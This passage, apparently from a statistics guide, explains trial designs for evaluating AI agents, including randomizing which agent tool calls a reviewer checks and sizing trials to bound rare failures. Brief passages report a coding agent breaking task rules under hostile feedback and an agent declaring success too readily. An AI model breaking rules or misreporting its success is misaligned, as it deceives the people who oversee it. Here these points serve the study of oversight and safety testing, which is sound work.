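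After a lapse, about 69% of patients returned to the clinic if they had a navigator, and about the same share returned with messages and vouchers, compared with 56% with standard outreach. The more important outcome was whether patients' virus was suppressed at the end of the study. Navigators raised the share with a suppressed virus by 21.6 percentage points over standard outreach, while messages with vouchers raised it by 6.8 points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

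The table compares four complete regimes with standard care throughout. Figures are differences in percentage points over two years, with 95% confidence intervals.

| First step | After a lapse | After a year without one | Time in care | Viral suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | Navigator | Continue | +7.2 (3.7 to 10.7) | +8.2 (2.2 to 14.2) |
| Messages | Messages and voucher | Continue | +4.4 (0.6 to 8.2) | +2.9 (−3.6 to 9.5) |
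| Standard | Navigator | Continue | +4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) | +4.3 (−0.2 to 8.8) |
| Voucher | Standard outreach | Stop | +2.2 (−1.4 to 5.9) | −2.0 (−8.2 to 4.2) |

Vouchers would have been a clear success in a trial that ended after one year. But the policy of giving vouchers for a year and then stopping, with only standard outreach for patients who lapsed, was not detectably better than standard care. This is a real example of Murphy's point that the best first step depends on what follows it.

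The regime that added only navigators raised viral suppression by about four points, far less than the 21.6 points that navigators achieved among patients who had lapsed. This is about what one would expect, because only 18% of all patients lapsed in the first year.

Geng and colleagues planned five comparisons with standard care, including three of those in the table. They added the comparison for the standard-then-navigator regime afterwards, so it deserves less trust. They did not adjust any of the intervals for the number of comparisons. Midway through the trial, they also changed the main outcome for comparing regimes from viral suppression to time in care, because clinics had begun to monitor viral load more consistently and to switch failing treatments sooner.

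The trial gives good evidence that some adaptive regimes beat standard care, but much weaker evidence about which is best. *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* (Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues, 2022) estimates viral suppression at 83.0% for vouchers followed by navigators and 82.8% for messages followed by navigators. In both regimes, patients who don't lapse continue with their first treatment. A health service could reasonably choose between the two on cost.

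### More precision from the same patients

Only 237 to 489 of the 1,692 patients with a known viral outcome fitted any one regime. The researchers used *targeted maximum likelihood estimation*, a doubly robust method. It predicted patients' outcomes from characteristics such as age, sex, alcohol use and immune-cell count, and from later information such as viral load at the second randomization. This *covariate adjustment* helps because the predictions account for some of the variation between patients that has nothing to do with treatment.

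Montoya and colleagues compared this method with three versions of inverse probability weighting. The weighting methods gave confidence intervals 1.92 to 2.40 times as wide. Three of the five planned comparisons showed a significant difference with the adjusted method, but none did with any of the weighting methods. Since halving the width of an interval normally takes four times as many patients, the trial would have needed roughly four to six times as many patients to get equally narrow intervals from weighting.

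However, part of this advantage comes from how the intervals are calculated. In simulations based on ADAPT-R, the two weighting methods that estimated the randomization probabilities from the data gave 95% intervals that contained the true value over 99% of the time, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Based on how much the estimates actually varied, the better of these methods would have needed only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many patients as the adjusted one. That is still a large reduction in sample size, and the adjustment uses information that the clinics were already collecting.

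The simplest weighting method, which used the planned probabilities and divided by the total number of patients, did much worse. For the regime that starts with messages and adds vouchers after a lapse, it estimated viral suppression at 11 points below standard care, while the adjusted estimate was three points above. One reason is that, by chance, only 548 patients started on messages instead of the expected 603. With this method, such a shortfall lowers the estimate as if fewer patients had succeeded.

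### Adapting the design for an AI agent

A SMART for an AI agent needs the same parts, but its designers have to decide what each part corresponds to in the agent's work. An agent may take dozens of steps in a single case, and most are too minor to randomize separately. It is better to define a stage by an event than by a step number, since the agent's twelfth step could be a refund in one case and a routine question in another. ADAPT-R did this by randomizing patients a second time when they lapsed or after a year without a lapse. The support company could start its second stage after the first failed fix or after 24 hours without a solution.

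The response measure has to be available immediately, but the agent's own statement that it has solved the problem is a poor choice. If opening B made the agent declare success too readily, many unsolved cases would never reach the second randomization. The estimate of the policy's value would still be valid, because the response measure is part of the policy, but the policy would leave customers with unsolved problems. An automated test or the customer's confirmation would be a better measure.

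The final outcome can be graded rather than a plain success or failure. To compare two regimes, Ghosh and Chakraborty take the chance that a random patient under one does better than a random patient under the other, and divide it by the chance of the reverse. This ratio would suit a company that grades cases as solved, partly solved or unsolved.

The available options depend on the history of the case. The agent may not be allowed to issue a refund above a certain amount, and a handover may be impossible at night. The trial's software should record which options were available at each randomization and the probability of each, or analysts can't calculate the weights. If the agent doesn't carry out its assigned option, the case should still count under that option, because dropping such cases would undo the randomization. ADAPT-R had a few such lapses, with 17 of the 209 patients assigned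 to stop text messages receiving more than four further messages.

The agent also shouldn't have access to a case's later assignments. In ADAPT-R, neither staff nor patients knew a patient's second assignment until the patient qualified for it. If an agent could see in its instructions that the case would go to a human next, it might behave differently at the first step. The simplest precaution is to make the second random draw only when the case reaches the second step.

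The number of possible actions is a harder problem. An agent that writes free text almost never sends the same message twice, so a trial can't have a branch for each message. With even 20 options at the second stage, each would get only ten of the 200 unresolved cases, and each of those ten would count as 40 cases.

One solution is to group the actions into a few categories, such as asking for information, proposing a fix and handing over, and to randomize only the category. The agent chooses the details. The results apply to each category as that agent carries it out, so they may not hold for a newer model, which might ask for information much better or much worse.

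Another option is to randomize which policy is in control. Each case would be randomly assigned to the old or new policy for the opening, then randomly assigned again for the follow-up if it remains unresolved. This creates four embedded regimes however many actions each policy can take, and shows whether an improvement comes from the opening or the follow-up. But in two of the four regimes, one policy has to take over a conversation that the other started, and it may do this badly even if it would do well on its own.

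When the old and new policies would choose the same action, the case needs no randomization and can count towards both. If they agree on the opening action in 70% of cases, only the other 30% need to be randomized at that point. This leaves more data for each policy and gives fewer customers an unfamiliar treatment.

Randomizing people more than once doesn't help much in comparing whole policies that differ on many small decisions, such as whether to ask another question at each turn. A coin toss at every turn would soon create too many sequences to compare. Researchers can still randomize at every decision to estimate the effect of each kind of action, without ranking whole policies. If they only need to know whether the new policy is better than the old one, they can use a two-arm trial, which works however many decisions the policies involve.

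## How can randomizing inside a single task show which decisions matter?

A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes at many decision points within each case, sometimes hundreds, to estimate how much one kind of action helps. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) for phone apps that prompt people to change their habits. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues used it on AI agents in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). They randomly chose which of an agent's actions a reviewer would check first, and measured whether the checks led to more successful tasks.

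### Prompts to walk

Klasnja's team illustrated the design with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly sends either a suggestion, such as walking to the water cooler, or nothing. That makes 210 randomizations per person. The researchers count the person's steps soon after each one and compare the counts that followed a suggestion with those that didn't.

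A series of 210 yes-or-no choices has about 10⁶³ possible sequences, far too many for a SMART to compare. A micro-randomized trial instead estimates the effect of one suggestion, averaged over the suggestions that came before it. Each person contributes moments with and without a suggestion, so the trial needs few people. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give 80% power to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available for only half of the suggestions.

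In *MCMTC*, Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022) recommend a SMART for conditions that change over weeks or months and a micro-randomized trial for those that change over days, hours or minutes. Researchers can also combine the two, according to d3c's *Trial Designs*, a University of Michigan guide. The support company could use a SMART to study when to hand a case to a human and micro-randomize smaller steps along the way.

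*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the HeartSteps researchers chose how long to count steps and how many suggestions to send. They counted steps over 30 minutes, because 15 minutes might not give people time to act and an hour would include too much unrelated walking. They first planned to send two suggestions a day, but in a pilot about one a day went unseen because people had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket. So they raised the probability of sending a suggestion to 60%, or an average of three a day.

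The app never sent a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. Qian and colleagues note that the results therefore apply only to apps that follow the same rule.

More steps in the next half hour may not mean more exercise overall, since someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, developed a way to estimate how one suggestion affects an outcome at the end of the study. In the HeartSteps data, early suggestions appeared to have a larger effect on final activity than late ones. Testing AI agents requires this kind of analysis because the outcome that matters, such as whether a case was resolved, usually comes at the end.

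Qian also shows that the effect of one suggestion depends on how often the trial sends the others. If suggestions become less effective when they come one after another, a trial that sends more of them will show a smaller effect for each. Likewise, the effect of reviewing one of an agent's actions depends on how often the trial reviews the others.

Decision points can follow events instead of a fixed schedule. In the *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI tool whenever they chose, and after each session the system randomly picked one of four ways to review it. The number and timing of randomizations therefore differed by student. They also differ between an agent's cases, because the agent decides how many actions to take.

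### Randomly reviewing an agent's actions

An AI agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as to look up or cancel an order. In the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues, the test software froze each call that the agent proposed and chose at random, with even odds, whether to have a reviewer check the call before it ran or to run it immediately. The agent then continued, and the software made a new random choice for its next call.

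The reviewer was another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, doing a check that a company might ask a person to do. In the customer-service test, it could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. It could see the store's rules and the conversation so far, but it couldn't search the customer database itself.

Suppose the support company tries this with an agent that makes two tool calls in every case, first looking up an order and then changing it. Here are some invented results:

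| Lookup reviewed? | Change reviewed? | Cases resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 77% |

The benefits of the two reviews overlap, because checking the change catches many of the errors that checking the lookup would have prevented. The value of reviewing the lookup therefore depends on what happens afterwards, and Sawarni and colleagues define three quantities to deal with this:

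- *The effect of one review when later reviews stay random.* Half of the changes get a review whether or not the lookup did. The agent resolves 73.5% of cases with a reviewed lookup and 67.5% of the others, a difference of 6 points.
- *The effect of one review when no review follows.* For the lookup, this is 70% minus 60%, or 10 points.
- *The gain from a whole review policy, compared with never reviewing.* Reviewing only changes gains 15 points, and reviewing both calls gains 17.

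Statisticians call an effect of changing a single decision a *blip*. For a decision with history h, and a rule π for all later reviews, it is:

blip(h; π) = E[Y | review now, then follow π] − E[Y | don't review now, then follow π]

Y is the final outcome and E is its average over cases with history h. The blip is the effect with later reviews still random if π is the trial's random choice, or with no later reviews if π is "never review". To get a figure for one kind of call, such as order cancellations, the researchers average the blips over all calls of that kind that the agent proposed during the trial.

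A policy's gain can differ from this average. Reviewing a change adds 15 points if nobody reviewed the lookup, but 7 if somebody did. Half of the trial's changes follow a reviewed lookup, so the average is 11. A company that never reviews lookups would gain 15 points by reviewing changes.

### What each estimate assumes

All three estimates require that reviews in one case don't affect other cases, that the recorded outcome is the one the assigned reviews would produce, that the assignments are random given the history, and that positivity holds. The design guarantees the last two.

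Estimating the effect when later reviews remain random requires no further assumption about how reviews work. The researchers used a doubly robust estimator with the known probability of one half. Its correction term gives each outcome a weight of two, however many other calls the case contains, because the effect is defined with those calls randomized as they were in the trial.

The other two quantities involve a different review rule from the trial's, so estimating them faces the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation. If a case has ten calls, only one trajectory in 512 has no review after the first call. To use the other trajectories too, the researchers fitted a *structural nested mean model*, an equation for how the effect of a review depends on the history of the case. In the customer-service test, the model had 24 inputs, including which tool the agent wanted to use, whether an earlier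 call had returned an error and whether an earlier review had changed anything. Its coefficients differed between four phases of a case, such as before and after the agent had identified the customer.

They estimated the model using *g-estimation*, which works backwards from the last decision. In the two-call example, the analyst starts with the order change, where a review adds 15 points if the lookup went unreviewed and 7 if it was reviewed. The analyst then subtracts those effects from the outcomes. Half of the cases with a reviewed lookup also had a reviewed change, so their average falls by 3.5 points, from 73.5% to 70%. The average for the other cases falls by 7.5 points, from 67.5% to 60%. The remaining difference of 10 points is the correct effect of reviewing the lookup when no review follows.

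This works only if the equation is right. If the analyst had assumed that reviewing a change always adds the same amount, the model would have used 11 points for both groups. The averages would have fallen to 68% and 62%, and the estimated effect would have been 6 points instead of 10. With two calls, the analyst could check that assumption against the cases that had no second review, but when cases are long, there may be almost none to use.

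The value of a whole policy comes from applying similar corrections to every case:

value of π = E[ Y + Σₜ (π(hₜ) − aₜ) × blip(hₜ; π) ]

Here aₜ is 1 if the trial reviewed call t and 0 if not, and π(hₜ) is 1 if the policy would have reviewed it and 0 if not. The formula adds the effect of each review that only the policy would have made and subtracts the effect of each review that only the trial made. The average outcome in the example trial is 70.5%. To estimate the value of never reviewing, the analyst subtracts 10 points for the half of cases with a reviewed lookup and an average of 11 points for the half with a reviewed change. This gives 70.5 − 5 − 5.5 = 60%, the correct value.

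### Results in simulated customer service

Sawarni's team first tested the method on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers. They tested two agents, one running on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent ran 228 tasks ten times each, producing 2,280 randomized trajectories per agent.

For GPT-5 nano, reviews increased success both for calls that read information and for calls that changed something. The benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but the confidence interval for payment changes included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviews was close to zero across all reading calls but positive when the agent looked up account details.

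The researchers checked the model's predictions by running nine review policies directly with the GPT-5 nano agent, 456 runs each. Each policy reviewed every call of one kind, such as requests for order details, and no others. All nine policies were better than never reviewing, both in the model's predictions and in the direct runs. The direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine.

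This is encouraging, since a correct model would miss roughly one time in nine, but the test isn't very demanding. An interval can contain the direct estimate simply because it is wide, and a success rate from 456 runs has its own margin of error of up to 4.6 points. The nine policies were also simple. The estimate for a policy that reviewed calls only after certain combinations of earlier events would depend much more on whether the model had captured how reviews interact.

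Running the nine policies directly took 4,104 trajectories, compared with 2,280 for the randomized study. The saving grows with each additional policy, because researchers can estimate the value of a tenth policy from the data they already have.

The confidence intervals treat all 2,280 trajectories as independent, although they are repeated runs of the same 228 tasks. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how well reviews would work on new tasks.

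### One tool among many

In a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, the agent used 33 tools on a simulated phone for tasks like sending messages and setting reminders. The score measured how closely the agent met each task's requirements and included partial credit. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls in the broad category of time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls to one tool, which turns a date and time into a timestamp, raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

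The evidence that this agent needs help with timestamps is weak, because the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls and didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. The timestamp interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a simple correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. That p-value would also miss the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims in trials of how AI affects people's performance.

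Sawarni and colleagues treat the result as worth further study and suggest a separate trial with the comparison specified in advance. They also chose the structure of their ToolSandbox model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice. This affects the estimates for whole policies and for reviews with no later reviews, but not the doubly robust estimates.

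The same design can show when an agent is most vulnerable. In a third experiment, researchers randomly gave a coding agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash either a neutral note or hostile feedback encouraging it to break the task's rules after each failed attempt. The hostile feedback increased violations more when the agent had few attempts left or had nearly finished the task, so a test that inserted it only at the start would have underestimated the risk.

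### Deciding where people should keep reviewing

Suppose the support company's staff check every tool call that the new policy makes, and the company wants to give the policy more autonomy. Positivity fails because no call runs unchecked, and the company's records contain no data on what happens without a check. The company could let a randomly chosen 10% of low-risk calls run unreviewed and give each of them a weight of ten. Compared with a 50% chance of skipping review, this would make the estimates less precise but expose fewer customers to unchecked actions.

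The results would show where checks make the most difference. In the two-call example, reviewing only order changes gains 15 of the 17 points that reviewing everything would, with half the work. If staff stopped checking lookups, they would lose about two points but could spend the time saved on harder cases.

The company shouldn't stop reviewing a kind of call just because the interval for its effect includes zero. In the retail test, the interval for payment changes included zero, which could mean either that reviews don't help or that the trial had too little data to tell. It is safer to remove a review only when the upper end of the interval is below a loss the company would accept. For rarely used tools, there may never be enough data for this.

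An average success rate also counts every failure equally, so an unanswered question counts the same as a refund sent to the wrong person. The company should keep reviewing every call that could do serious harm and exclude those calls from the randomization, as HeartSteps excluded people who were driving. The trial would then provide no evidence for removing those reviews later.

Results from an AI reviewer may not apply to people, because GPT-6 Luna doesn't get tired or build up a queue. Staff who check half of all calls may be less careful than staff who check a tenth, so the effect of each review could change once the company cuts their workload. If cases wait for a busy reviewer, reviews in one case delay others, which violates the assumption that cases don't affect each other.

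The agents in these experiments were small models, and the researchers set the reviewer to reason harder than the agents it checked. Sawarni and colleagues point out that reviews might help stronger agents less, or help them in different places. The support company would therefore have to run the trial with its own agent and reviewers. It should then test the review policy it chooses on new cases, for the same reason that researchers test a policy learned from a SMART in a second trial.

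### Randomizing the agent in live sessions

Arena, a company that ranks AI models using data from the public, randomizes real users' sessions instead of individual decisions. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, treats an agent as a set of components, such as the main model, the tools and the instructions, and randomly selects components for each session. The first rankings covered only the main model, which decides which tools to call. Arena estimates how much each model improves outcomes compared with a baseline, typically one that gives every option an equal chance of being selected.

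This method has an advantage over a benchmark because it draws on a large number of real users. In one week, people gave Agent Arena 160,480 tasks, including writing code, doing research and making documents. But comparing models over whole sessions doesn't show which decisions made one model do better than another, or where a human check would have helped.

Outcomes are also harder to define when no benchmark supplies the right answer. Agent Arena started with five signals:

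- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent successfully acted on corrections
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Two of these signals caused problems because they used only part of the randomized data. The recovery score counted only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. A model that fails only on the hardest commands would also look slow to recover. The same problem arises in Murphy's alcohol example, where the patients still unwell after the drug differed from those still unwell after therapy. The original score for acting on corrections had a similar fault, since models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass.

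Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the company redefined the correction score on 30 September 2026 to cover every turn of a conversation that Arena can judge. On 12 October, it redefined the recovery score to count failures per command. Many models' scores shifted after the October change, although the models were the same.

The support company could randomize at both levels by assigning each case to the old or new policy at the start, then randomly choosing which low-risk calls to review in the cases the new policy handles. This would show whether the new policy does better and which reviews contribute to its success. However, the company would be comparing the old policy with a new one that had some of its calls reviewed. If it later removed most of those reviews, it would release a different system from the one it had tested.

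## How many cases does a trial need?

The support company needs about 1,800 cases to compare its old and new policies in a two-arm trial. Randomizing unresolved cases a second time raises that to between 2,500 and 3,100. Showing that the new policy causes a serious failure less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases. These numbers come from short formulas that depend on assumptions about how the cases will turn out. If those assumptions are wrong, the trial can be far too small.

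### Comparing two policies

Suppose the old policy resolves a share p₁ of cases, the new one resolves p₂, and the company gives n cases to each. The observed difference will miss the true one by luck. Its typical error, the *standard error*, is:

standard error = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With a two-sided false positive rate of 5%, the company declares a difference only if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives:

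n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For success rates of 80% and 85%, this is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 cases per arm and 1,800 in all. The calculation assumes that the company analyses the results only once, at the end. Repeated analyses require a stricter rule.

The difference between the policies affects the number of cases most because the formula squares it. Detecting a ten-point gain takes about 200 cases per arm, and a gain of 2.5 points takes about 3,800. Raising the power to 90% would increase the 900 to about 1,200. Keeping 80% power but using the 0.005 threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would increase it to about 1,530.

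The company doesn't have to split its cases evenly. If it gives the new policy a smaller share, it needs more cases in total but exposes fewer customers to the new policy:

| Share given to the new policy | Cases under the new policy | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 460 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 405 | 40,500 |

The number of new-policy cases needed (middle column) never falls below 400, however many old-policy cases the company adds, because chance variation in the new policy's results still limits the trial's precision. At 10,000 cases a month, a 10% share would take about two weeks and a 1% share about four months. The 10% share seems better, since a 1% share would expose only 55 fewer customers to the new policy. The smaller share still makes sense as a first step to catch large failures.

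Improving the policy before the trial can reduce the number of cases a trial needs by more than refining the statistics can. *Smart Start* (Ferstad, Prahalad and colleagues, 2024) used pilot data from 95 young people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose readings clinicians reviewed remotely, to simulate trials in which staff could review only some of 200 patients each week. For a 90% predicted chance of success in a 52-week trial, staff had to review 90 patients a week if they chose those with the worst recent readings, but only 15 if they chose those a model predicted would benefit most. However, the simulations reused data from the same 95 patients, and a model that has learned who benefits in one group may be less accurate in another.

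Adjusting for what the company knows about a case at the start also helps, as it did in ADAPT-R. Adjusting for a characteristic that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome reduces the required number of cases by about a quarter. Missing outcomes increase that number. If the company expects to lose track of 10% of cases, it should start with 2,000 instead of 1,800.

### The price of a second randomization

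In a SMART, only some of the cases that begin with the right opening go on to follow the rest of a given regime. Seewald, Kidwell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens*, express the cost as a number by which to multiply the size of a two-arm trial. They assume even odds at each randomization and a comparison between two regimes that open differently. If r is the share of cases resolved at the first stage, the multipliers are:

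| Cases randomized again | Multiplier | Total if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a two-arm trial) | 1 | 1,800 |
| Unresolved cases after one of the openings | (3 − r)/2 | 2,170 |
| Unresolved cases after either opening | 2 − r | 2,530 |
| All cases | 2 | 3,600 |

The factor of 2 − r follows from the weights. Resolved cases count double and unresolved ones count four times, so with N cases in the trial, the variance of a regime's estimated value is:

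variance = [2r × D₁ + 4(1 − r) × D₀] / N

D₁ is the average squared distance between the outcomes of resolved cases and the regime's value, D₀ is the same average for unresolved cases, and D is the average over all cases. The variance in a two-arm trial is 2D/N. If D₁ and D₀ both equal D, the ratio of the staged trial's variance to the two-arm trial's is r + 2(1 − r), or 2 − r.

That is an approximation, and the formula gives too small a number if outcomes vary more among unresolved cases. In *Comparing cluster-level dynamic treatment regimens using sequential, multiple assignment, randomized trials*, NeCamp, Kilbourne and Almirall (2016) make a similar assumption and advise concern only if researchers expect much more variation among non-responders or a response rate well above one half. When Seewald and colleagues deliberately broke their version of the assumption in simulations of the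 2 − r design, power fell from the intended 80% to 76% at worst.

The support company has more reason to worry, because in the earlier example 95% of the cases that B resolved at once were still fine a month later, compared with 70% of those handed to a human. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the unresolved cases, for which D₀ is 0.23, while D₁ is only 0.06 for the resolved ones. Suppose the competing regime, with a value of 80%, also resolves 60% of cases at once, and 95% of those are still fine a month later. The multiplier is then about 1.73 instead of 1.4, and the trial needs about 3,100 cases. With 2,500, its power would be only 71%.

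Simulation would reveal this problem before the trial. An analyst generates thousands of artificial trials from the expected success rates, analyses each one and counts how many detect the difference. Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, developed a version based on data from a pilot SMART with 48 cancer patients, supplemented by information about the patients in an earlier trial. Their simulated patients could drop out at either stage and respond at different rates to different first treatments, which the usual calculators don't allow. The required sample sizes were close to a standard calculator's for large effects but not for small ones. A simulation based on 48 patients can also be wrong, so the company should try several plausible sets of success rates and plan for an unfavourable one.

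Answering a question about a single stage often takes far fewer cases. In the example, retrying succeeded in 85% of unresolved cases and handing over in 70%. Detecting that difference takes about 240 unresolved cases, which requires about 600 cases that open with B. Petrakos and colleagues cite a review in which 96% of published protocols planned enough participants only for single-stage comparisons like this one, though some also aimed to compare whole regimes. A reader who sees "no significant difference between regimes" in such a trial should check what it was sized to detect.

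### Finding the best policy

A trial that can compare two named regimes may still be too small to find the best policy. To use the method of Rose and colleagues, researchers first choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible one. Under the simpler of two sets of assumptions, the required number of cases is:

n = (z × σ / ε)²

For a 90% probability of staying within the tolerance, z is 1.28. σ describes how precisely the trial can estimate the best policy's value, and researchers have to get it from a pilot or expert judgement. Without either, Rose and colleagues suggest using the spread of outcomes under standard care. That spread is 0.4 for the support company, so the trial needs about 660 cases for a tolerance of two percentage points and about 2,600 for one point.

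These figures are probably too low. The shortcut treats every randomized case as at least as informative as a case handled by the best policy, although many randomized cases will not match that policy. It also relies on a correct model of how outcomes depend on a case's history.

In Rose and colleagues' simulations, when tailoring treatment to the patient brought no benefit, comparing the best fixed treatment sequence with standard care took 74 patients, while finding a near-best policy took 277. When tailoring helped most, the numbers were closer, at 251 and 352. With data that broke the model's assumptions, however, the formula for finding a near-best policy gave sample sizes of 586 to 866 in the no-benefit and greatest-benefit cases, while the simple comparison needed 70 and 103. In that setting, a trial sized from a 50-patient pilot could have as little as 72% power, instead of the intended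 90%, to show that the best policy beat standard care.

Another approach is to name a set of regimes that very probably includes the best one. The required size then depends on how the regimes' estimated values vary together, because chance variation in a case's outcome affects the estimate for every regime that shares the case. In one example from *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (2018), the trial needed 400 to 450 people, but assuming equal variances and no correlation would have led to a planned size of about 100.

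### Showing that a policy is no worse

Sometimes the company only needs to know that the new policy is not much worse than the old one, for instance because the new one is cheaper or answers faster. The new policy is *non-inferior* if it is not worse than the old one by more than a stated *margin*. The company chooses the margin before the trial, based on how much loss it would accept in return for the other benefits. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) and declares non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

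The sample-size formula stays the same except that its denominator becomes (p₂ − p₁ + margin)². If both policies resolve 80% of cases, a margin of five points requires about 1,000 cases per arm, and a margin of two points requires about 6,300. If the new policy is actually five points better, showing that it is no more than five points worse takes only about 225 cases per arm. A company that expects an improvement can therefore rule out a substantial loss with far fewer cases than it needs to show the improvement.

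A wide margin allows a small trial but weakens its conclusion. *Shortening of treatment duration in patients with chronic hepatitis C* describes a trial whose planners assumed that 78% of patients would respond in both groups and accepted a difference of up to 15 points. With that margin and the 144 patients per group planned for a later comparison, they could have called a treatment non-inferior even if its true response rate was in the high 60s. The trial stopped early with 31 and 51 patients in those groups, so it could reliably have ruled out only a loss of about 26 points.

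A finding of "no significant harm" is weak evidence that a new policy is safe, because trials with few cases are the most likely to produce it. Suppose the old policy resolves 80 of 100 cases and the new one resolves 72 of 100. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20-point loss to a 4-point gain. A trial of this size would miss a true 10-point loss more than 60% of the time. Comparing the new policy's 100 cases with the 9,900 others that the old policy handled that month would reduce that to about 40%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

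Losses within the margin can also add up over several releases. If each of five new versions is three points worse than the one before, every version could pass a five-point margin while the success rate falls by 15 points. The company can prevent this by comparing later versions with the original policy's success rate, or by keeping some cases under the original policy.

### Failures too rare to appear

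Some serious failures, such as a tenfold insulin dose, may be too rare to appear in a trial. If a serious failure has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of the n cases had a serious failure.

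| Cases without a serious failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Utah used a threshold of 250 cases in a pilot of AI prescription renewals. Even if none of the 250 has a serious failure, the result is compatible with a rate of one serious failure in 83 cases. The support company could collect 30,000 cases in three months if the new policy handled every case, but would need 25 years at 100 cases a month. A single serious failure in the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to 1.6 in 10,000, and the company would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

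Drug regulators accept similar limits. ICH, which sets shared standards for them, accepts 100 patients treated for a year as part of a new drug's safety record. If none has a serious adverse event, regulators can be reasonably sure that the one-year rate of such events is no higher than 3%. ICH expects about 1,500 people to take the drug in total. By the rule of three, that is enough to rule out common harms, but not a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

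The bound also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. When a study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed patients. If the company's reviewers catch only half of serious failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. If 50 of the 250 clean cases came from customers writing in Spanish, the failure rate for those customers could still be as high as 6%.

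Comparing two rare rates is even harder. If the old policy causes a serious failure in 1 of every 10,000 cases and the new policy in 2 of every 10,000, a trial needs about 235,000 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial the size of the support company's is too small for this.

The rule of three covers failures that reviewers know to look for, but developers also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next case brings a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 1,000 cases reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, that chance is about 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that developers can check after every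 test and use to decide when to stop. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a bound based on Good's estimate. Even when the chance of a new kind of failure is low, the risk of harm may not be, because one unseen kind could be catastrophic.

### Getting by with fewer than 30,000 cases

Few companies can wait for 30,000 clean cases, but those willing to accept stronger assumptions can use other evidence, for example by grading every error by severity. Suppose a company's records show that one moderate error in 50, such as quoting the wrong refund, leads to a serious one. Then 600 cases without a moderate error would be enough to show that moderate errors occur in fewer than one case in 200, and serious ones should therefore occur in fewer than one in 10,000. This assumes that the ratio stays the same under the new policy. A policy that makes fewer but stranger mistakes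 could rarely make moderate errors and still make serious ones too often.

Counting near misses can reduce the number of cases needed even more. A refund reaches a stranger only if the agent selects the wrong account and a later check misses the error. The company can test each step separately, including by giving the check wrong accounts on purpose. If each step passes 150 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of both failing in the same case is about (1.5/150)², or one in 10,000. Reaching this bound takes 300 tests instead of 30,000 cases.

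Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They studied tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, where a clean record means that the agent failed every test. The probability measured for each step must remain an upper limit in real use, whatever happened earlier in the case, so a low average probability is not enough. Suppose the agent and the check each fail in 1% of cases. Multiplying those rates suggests that both fail together in one case in 10,000, but if a single hidden cause, such as a corrupted customer record, is behind all the failures, both fail together in one case in 100.

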